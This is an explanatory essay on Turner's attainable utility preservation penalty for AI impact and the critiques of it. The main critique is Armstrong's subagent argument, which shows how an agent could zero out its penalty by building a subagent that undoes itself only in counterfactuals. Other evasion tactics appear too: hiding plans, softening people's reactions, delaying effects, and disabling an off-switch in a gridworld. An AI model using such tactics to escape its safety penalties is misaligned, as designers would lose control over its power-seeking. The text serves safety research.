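Turner defends AUP by separating the idea from any formula for it. In what he calls "AUP conceptual", an agent receives its primary reward minus a scaled penalty for how much its actions change its power, however power should be measured. The formulas in his papers are attempts to capture this idea. An impact measure can therefore fail because the concept doesn't capture what people want, or because the formula doesn't capture the concept. Turner's objection to tripwires is that even a perfect measure of physical change would allow a catastrophe. He believes a perfect measure of power would not allow one if the conjecture is true, but he does not claim to have such a measure.

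This protects the concept from Demski's objection but leaves every actual formula exposed to it. In 2018 Turner wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if the core idea were wrong. But he thought the mathematics probably didn't capture quite what he wanted, and he already knew of several ways to game it. A commenter on Turner's proposal explained that fixing these one at a time was not reassuring, because if the formula doesn't capture the underlying concept, people should expect a bad case to exist even when nobody can think of one. This is very close to Yudkowsky's argument against patches.

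### Starting strict and relaxing the penalty

Even a perfect measure of power leaves open how much of it to allow. Turner works out the answer for an agent that chooses among a finite set of plans by maximizing

utility(plan) − impact(plan)/R

R sets how much one counts against the other, so a small R makes the agent cautious. In the illustration below, utility runs from 0 to 1 and the catastrophic plan has ten times the impact of the useful one.

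| Plan | Utility | Impact | Score at R = 1 | Score at R = 5 | Score at R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Make some paperclips | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | **0.3** | 0.45 |
| Take over the world's factories | 1 | 10 | −9 | −1 | **0.5** |

The agent does nothing until R passes 2, makes some paperclips until R reaches 18, and then takes over the factories. If designers start with a small R and raise it gradually, they get their paperclips long before the takeover becomes the best plan, and they can stop raising R at that point.

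Turner proves a general version. He calls a set of plans *α-buffered* if R must grow by a factor of at least 1 + α between the point where a reasonable plan is sure to be the agent's choice and the point where a catastrophic one could be. With utility between 0 and 1, this holds whenever

(impact of the smallest catastrophe) / (impact of the largest reasonable plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (utility of the best reasonable plan − utility of the worst)

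The comparison leaves out reasonable plans that another plan beats outright. If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans' utilities span at least 0.3, then α is 2 and R can triple safely. Designers don't have to list the catastrophic plans or know how badly the utility function overvalues them.

Turner's setup partly answers an objection from a researcher who writes as Vaniver. He argued that subtracting a penalty from a goal works only if designers specify both correctly, because an AI that greatly overvalues some outcome will pursue it despite a large, correctly measured penalty. In Turner's setup no outcome can be worth more than 1, so a small enough R deters the agent from incurring any given penalty. The objection applies again once R is large, and Turner proves that a large enough R makes the agent behave like an ordinary maximizer.

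The guarantee also does not cover the choice of a starting value for R. A threefold margin does not help if that value already permits a catastrophe, so Turner suggests starting at about the impact of making one paperclip and raising R by that amount each time. The tenfold gap is an assumption, and he admits that people would have to judge it informally. Demski disliked giving people a slider with safety at one end and capability at the other, and Turner worried about competitors who would move it too far toward capability or discard the penalty.

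Shah doubted that the gap exists. He expected AUP to block most interesting plans, both catastrophic and useful, and thought that relaxing it enough to allow the useful ones would also allow the catastrophic ones. Nobody has measured the gap for a capable agent in the real world. The gridworld and SafeLife results aren't evidence either way, because no plan in those environments is catastrophic in Turner's sense.

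Wei Dai pointed out that even if AUP worked, an AI that only avoids catastrophes could still cause plenty of smaller harm, so people couldn't safely use it for ordinary jobs like inventing a better widget. Turner accepts that AUP would probably stop an agent from securing humanity's future single-handedly, because that also takes power.

### Turner's odds

At the end of the series Turner put numbers on his claims:

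| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| The concept of AUP prevents catastrophe, assuming the conjecture | 85% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide class of real tasks, for agents below human level | 65% |
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

The top two probabilities multiply to about 60%, the chance he gave that the conjecture is true *and* the concept works. The 25% is for whether anyone could write a solution down as a compact formula, so even at his most optimistic, Turner thought such a formula unlikely. That estimate covers only *outer alignment*, roughly whether an objective would be safe if an agent really optimized it, and not whether training would produce such an agent.

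### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky says an impact measure must register every way of destroying a lot of value, but must not flag so many effects that no plan counts as low-impact. Counting affected particles fails the second requirement, because even a one-gram mass on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon. Arbital nevertheless describes the hope that some much simpler quantity sets an upper limit on the impact on everything people care about, and that aliens with quite different values might arrive at the same measure. Turner's concept of power is a natural candidate for this quantity.

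The *Omni Test* is the most demanding version of the standard. An impact measure passes if an AI that suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe still could not greatly influence the future without receiving a high impact score.

Turner wrote in 2018 that AUP passes, but called the result trivial. His formula at the time divided each penalty by the impact of making one paperclip, a small reference action. An all-powerful agent can reverse anything, so making a paperclip doesn't change what it can achieve, and the reference impact is zero. A special rule then sets the penalty at 1.01 for every action except doing nothing. Since no plan can score more than 1, the agent does nothing.

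This case depends entirely on the special rule. An agent that can already bring about any outcome has no power to gain, and it loses none by rearranging the galaxy, so a penalty on changes in power would be about zero whatever it did. AUP is designed to stop an agent from becoming powerful, and it is much less effective against one that already is. This matters if people give an agent control of factories or weapons before they turn the penalty on.

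### If reward is not the agent's goal

Turner later came to believe that reward shapes a model during training without necessarily becoming its goal. This view undermines the argument more fundamentally, and Turner has added a warning to that effect to several of these essays.

The conjecture and the power-seeking theorems are both about policies that are *optimal* for a reward function. If training doesn't produce agents that optimize their reward, we can't infer much from either about what trained agents will do. Turner wrote in October 2024 that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting the main power-seeking paper so that it stops misleading people on this point. The same reasoning weakens the case for the proposed remedy, because subtracting a penalty for power from the reward does not ensure that the trained agent will avoid power, and the relaxation guarantee assumes an agent that chooses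 the plan with the highest score. The SafeLife results still hold because they record how trained agents behaved, whatever those agents were aiming at.

When he finished his doctorate in 2022, Turner was already calling AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence, and he said he should have stopped working on impact measures much sooner. He was still pleased that preserving one random objective had produced cautious behaviour in complicated environments. Another former impact-measure researcher, replying to Turner's retrospective, agreed that such measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion.

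By 2024 Turner also found the old examples quaint. He thought a robot built on a language model would probably understand that cleaning a room doesn't include smashing the vases, and would be more likely to break one by misjudging its movements than by misunderstanding the task. He still thought AUP might be useful for training language-model agents to check with their users before taking a high-impact action, though he added that asking them to might be enough.

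## Armstrong's subagent objection and Turner's revised penalty

Turner knew from the start that an agent could game the AUP formula. His 2018 proposal describes several "strange tactics" for doing so:

- The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it matching observations. The auxiliary goals in that version scored only the agent's actions and observations, so its attainable utilities would stay the same while it pursued its real task without limit.
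- The agent sets events in motion early that will cancel a penalty later.
- It delays a large effect until after the period that the formula covers.
- It hides its plans or softens people's reactions to them, because a strong reaction would count as impact.

Turner expected that there were more ways to evade the penalty. To block them, he proposed *intent verification*, which tests whether each action helps with the task. If an action doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would, it incurs a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out. Turner reasoned that every evasion includes at least one step, such as building a device, that serves only to reduce the penalty.

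Armstrong doubted that this test could tell evasion from a modest plan, because any plan short of the best one includes steps that set the agent's goal back. Turner replied that a step can fall short of the best and still beat doing nothing, as making one paperclip does. Armstrong then described a machine that asks an agent how many paperclips to make. The agent answers "one", and the machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. Confirming is a bad choice for an agent that wants paperclips, but a low-impact agent has to do it. Another commenter noticed that in a fully predictable world the agent could often act later with the same result, so acting now would fail the test and the agent would wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed about such worlds but expected them to be uncommon. He left the details of intent verification open, and the 2019 formula doesn't include it.

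Armstrong's main objection concerns subagents. Turner had argued in 2018 that building a powerful successor would have about as much impact as becoming one, because the agent's abilities would rise if it could control the successor and fall if it couldn't, since the successor would get in its way. AUP penalizes changes in either direction, so Armstrong set out to design a subagent that would leave the agent's abilities unchanged.

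### The robot that never learns to teleport

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) describes a robot in a very long corridor. The robot's primary reward comes from a distant blue button. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares. A robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that no robot can reach on foot.

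Suppose the red button is worth 100 and γ is 0.9. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square, so it could be on the red button in three turns, and its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9³, or 72.9. This would be 81 if the robot were one move closer to the glowing square, and about 65.6 if it were one move further away. So far, AUP with a heavy penalty works as intended. The robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square, and reaches the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport.

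Now suppose there are spare parts near the robot's starting point. The robot assembles a second robot while staying two moves from the glowing square. During construction, its fastest way to the red button is still to walk to the glowing square, so its attainable utility never changes. When the subagent is ready, the first robot does nothing from then on. AUP compares each no-op with a no-op, so the penalty is always zero. The subagent steps onto the glowing square and teleports to the blue button, where any robot earns the primary reward. This beats walking whenever the walk would take at least three turns longer than the construction.

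### Why the penalty comes to zero

Armstrong also gave a general version of the argument. He assumed that the agent can build the subagent in one action, written a_SA, and that the subagent can see what the agent is trying to do. The agent gives it this program for the next turn:

1. If the agent has started to maximize an auxiliary reward Rᵢ, take yourself apart.
2. Otherwise, pursue the primary reward.

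Because a Q-value assumes optimal action afterwards, Qᵢ(s, a_SA) is the value the agent would get if it built the subagent and then switched to maximizing Rᵢ. Under that assumption the subagent dismantles itself and leaves the world as if nobody had built it. This is true of every auxiliary reward, so

Qᵢ(s, a_SA) = Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every i, and Penalty(s, a_SA) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a_SA) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = 0

In reality the agent never switches to Rᵢ, so the subagent never dismantles itself.

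Self-destruction is the simplest way to get this result, but a subagent that can help or hinder the agent could also do so by exactly the amount that restores the old value. This is Armstrong's answer to Turner's argument that abilities must either rise or fall. Adding auxiliary rewards doesn't obviously prevent the strategy, because the subagent can see which one the agent has switched to and only has to match that value. The penalty doesn't have to be exactly zero either, only smaller than that of the alternatives, since almost anything useful incurs some penalty.

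Turner's longer comparison, in which the agent simulates several no-ops after each action, makes this workaround harder. The subagent can no longer tell the simulation from reality by watching the agent, because the agent is idle in both, so it must also preserve the agent's attainable utilities in the real world, at least as far ahead as the simulation runs. Armstrong treats this case as equivalent to using a different baseline, the world in which the agent never acted.

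### What changes with the baseline

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works through the combinations:

| What the measure penalizes | Stepwise inaction | Never-acted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Subagent defeats it | Subagent mostly defeats it |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Subagent defeats it | Measure survives |
| Changes in the world itself | Subagent defeats it | Measure survives |

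With stepwise inaction, an idle agent never incurs a penalty, whatever its subagent does. It can still incur one with the never-acted baseline, because the formula keeps comparing the present with a world that contains no subagent.

Even so, a penalty on gains mostly fails. In another of Armstrong's small worlds, a robot starts eight moves from the red button. It could reach the blue button in nine turns through a short corridor, but the corridor passes close to the red button, so the robot would be penalized for becoming better able to press it. Avoiding the penalty takes a 28-turn detour. A subagent can use the short corridor without penalty, because the first robot stays eight moves from the red button. Building a subagent therefore saves time if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

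The penalty still partly constrains the subagent. If the subagent's route ran over the red button, the first robot could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and the penalty would apply. The first robot must also give up control of the subagent, since the power to order it onto the red button would count as the robot's own ability to press it. The original rule that the robot must not become *able* to press the red button sooner weakens, for the subagent, to a rule against actually pressing it.

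A penalty on losses is harder to evade. Suppose the robot has to give the subagent its only pair of legs. The robot can then no longer reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls to zero and it is penalized for the loss. The robot can avoid this by keeping the subagent under its command and within reach of the button, but then the two together still have the ability that the penalty was meant to protect. Armstrong concluded that subagents let an agent become stronger than such measures allow, but not weaker.

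The subagent objection is a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, which penalizes only losses. But Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that relative reachability is not safe either. Once a subagent has made large gains in power possible, a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world drastically while keeping its old options open.

The last row of the table covers measures like *twenty billion questions*, an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. It tracks a huge number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes the agent if they differ from what they would have been had the agent never acted. The penalty applies whether the agent or a subagent caused the change. But this measures effects on the world, an approach Turner had given up. The never-acted baseline also led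 an AUP agent to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

### Escaping without a subagent

Armstrong thought the subagent was a clear example of a wider fault. AUP measures what an agent could do in future, so an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions. In the two-button world, a robot that disabled its own ability to turn while walking could go straight down the short corridor. It would pass the red button but could no longer step onto it, so its attainable utility would not rise. In the extreme case, the original agent sits boxed inside its subagent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The subagent is then really the original agent with a weaker penalty. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could also persuade a human to act for it.

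Counting the subagent's abilities as well is an obvious fix, but it requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong asks what would happen if the robot pushed a boulder past the red button instead. Nobody would say that the boulder could have chosen to turn. But momentum keeps the boulder on course just as a program keeps a simple robot on course, and Armstrong sees no principled difference between them. One commenter compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their child breaks a vase. People use an intricate set of social rules to decide this, and the commenter expected a robust impact measure to need something similar. Turner called responsibility a red herring and still expected a simple measure to work.

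### Can the agent build it without paying?

The zero-penalty result assumes that the agent builds the subagent in a single action. Building a real machine takes many steps, and Armstrong said this was the part of his argument most open to criticism. A half-finished robot that its builder can still reprogram is a useful tool for many goals, so building one may well raise the agent's attainable utilities.

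His answer is to choose the subagent's program before finishing its body. In his example, the robot assembles the body without legs, fixes a program that makes the subagent wait two turns before acting, and attaches the legs last. Because of the wait, the subagent can't interfere with the robot's route to the red button when the robot switches it on. He gives no proof for the general case, but he thinks a superintelligent agent will probably find a penalty-free method because nobody has proved that one is impossible.

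A reader named Flo, who summarized the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, was not convinced. If agents can build subagents, an agent's ability to achieve a goal may depend mostly on which subagents it could build. A subagent specialized for one auxiliary goal may be easier to build than a powerful general one. Building the general subagent could then use up time and materials that would have gone into specialized ones, which would reduce every attainable utility at once and incur a heavy penalty. Flo also doubted that a subagent committed to protecting the first agent's scores would be free to do much.

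Armstrong replied that the subagent has the same goal as its maker, primary reward minus penalty, but the penalty still refers to the maker's abilities rather than the subagent's. The subagent can therefore grow powerful while adjusting what its maker could attain. He later pointed to his finding that, with stepwise inaction, the subagent needs no constraint after its first action.

That deals with Flo's doubt about the subagent's freedom, but only partly with the resources needed to build it. Armstrong acknowledges that construction probably uses resources, which the subagent would have to make up for. Whether it could do so for every auxiliary goal depends on the world, and he shows it only for simple ones. Turner nevertheless called the subagent problem the main open challenge in impact measurement.

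### Turner's revised penalty

At the end of February 2020 Turner proposed a new formula. He began with the single auxiliary reward he had suggested as a measure of power, which equals 1 while the agent is switched on. A superintelligent agent could evade this too, by building a machine that detects any attempt to maximize survival and then holds the agent to its original chance of surviving. The agent could then gain any amount of power for its real task without changing the measured quantity.

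His repair was to use the primary reward R as the auxiliary reward:

λ · |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

An agent seeks power because power helps it achieve R, so Turner measured its ability to achieve R directly. The agent, however, maximizes R minus a penalty. If V_R is the most R the agent could collect from a state and V_AUP is the most it could collect after penalties, then V_R ≥ V_AUP in every state, because a penalty can only lower the total. Keeping V_R low therefore keeps V_AUP low too.

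Turner thought the revised penalty removed the reason to build a subagent. Armstrong's teleporting robot could leave its maker no better able to reach the red button, because it wasn't built to press the button. But it was built to collect R, and if the maker can do nothing while a subagent collects a great deal of R, the maker's own attainable R is already high and the penalty applies. A subagent that kept attainable R low to avoid the penalty would also reduce the reward it was built to collect.

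He then made three more changes:

- *Ignore immediate reward.* A Q-value includes the reward for the current step, so the formula above penalizes the agent for doing its job. Turner compared only what the agent could collect from the next state onwards. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing reward one step at a time is safe.
- *Rescale.* Dividing by Q_R(s, ∅) makes the penalty shrink as the agent grows more powerful. Turner divided instead by V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅), the amount the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. If that is zero, the agent does nothing.
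- *Penalize only increases.* A cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to collect R than an ambitious one, and Turner did not want to discourage it. The agent can also use up a one-off reward without paying for the lost opportunity.

The result is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V_R(s′) | a] − E[V_R(s′) | ∅], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

where s′ is the next state. Suppose a powerful agent could still collect 99 units of R after a no-op, 99.1 after a modest action and 99.5 after the best one. Leaving aside discounting and immediate reward, the old scale would make the penalty for the best action about 0.005λ. The new one makes it λ, and the modest action costs 0.2λ.

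Turner tested the formula in one gridworld, Correction. The new agent disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the original model-free agent did so when λ was 1 or less. The new agent also received no penalty for finishing the level, since finishing only lowers what it can attain afterwards. This is an improvement, but Correction contains nothing from which to build a subagent, so the test does not address Armstrong's objection.

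The new formula also removes the protection that random auxiliary rewards had given to crates and vases the task reward ignored, since an agent that tracks only R has no such reason to spare them. One critic added that the agent might switch between extremes as λ changed. Asked to put a strawberry on a plate, it might do nothing under a strong penalty and take over the world under a weaker one, with no penalty strength at which it only moved the strawberry. Turner left open whether the formula would produce mild behavior in richer worlds.

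### The gap in the no-op comparison

Armstrong replied by pointing out a problem that a commenter, Ofer, had noticed first. The revised formula still compares each action with a no-op, so the agent only has to avoid a penalty while building its subagent. After that, it can do nothing and incur no penalty.

Suppose construction takes ten turns. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent still for one turn and then maximize R if it is ready on time, or to maximize R immediately if it is ready a turn late. Whether the agent keeps building or pauses for a turn at any stage, the subagent starts maximizing R on turn twelve. The attainable R is the same either way, so the agent can keep building without penalty and wastes only one turn.

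Turner's argument that V_R limits V_AUP is still correct, but it doesn't help here. Attainable R is high throughout the construction. The penalty doesn't capture this because R is equally attainable after a no-op, when the agent can resume building. Armstrong traced the failure to the same general fault, that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change what the formula measures. Turner said he basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive.

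Turner stayed hopeful because critics had repeatedly announced a fatal problem with AUP, and each had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from a run of past ones. After five solved problems in a row, for example, it gives a 6/7 chance of solving the next. However, the rule treats the next problem as typical of the series, and this one had survived all his other improvements. Turner counted that as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder.

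### Is the subagent a nearest unblocked strategy?

Armstrong's example closely resembles Yudkowsky's story, in which a happiness-seeking AI builds a separate machine to administer heroin after a penalty stops it from doing so itself. Armstrong's robot builds a separate machine to teleport. The example also meets at least two of Yudkowsky's three conditions. First, both sides of the dispute assume an agent that chooses plans by their consequences. Second, the domain is rich, because the robot can assemble parts and write any program, including one that responds to the robot's own behavior. Turner accepted this assumption about the robot's abilities as fair but wanted it stated openly. The gridworlds in his 2019 experiments had no parts to assemble and no way to write programs, so no agent there could have built a subagent.

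Turner and Armstrong disagreed about the remaining condition, that designers can't fully specify what they want. Turner thought human values posed no difficulty here because designers write R themselves, so an agent's ability to achieve R should have an exact definition, much as checkmate does. He compared the problem to an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. Designers could ban each form of tampering in turn, but a better design removes the motive to tamper by having the agent judge future outcomes by its present goal. If power has an exact definition, one correct formula would end the series of patches. Armstrong's boulder example suggests that it may not, because it is unclear where an agent's own power stops and the things it has set in motion begin.

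Nobody appears to have settled the question since. Naiff and Goel repeated Armstrong's result three years later but did not propose a fix. Nayebi's 2025 design requires every subagent to inherit its maker's safety goals, but enforcing that rule would require a way to recognize subagents. Using a subagent is therefore a nearest unblocked strategy under both of Turner's formulas. His revision moved the loophole from the choice of auxiliary rewards to the definition of doing nothing.
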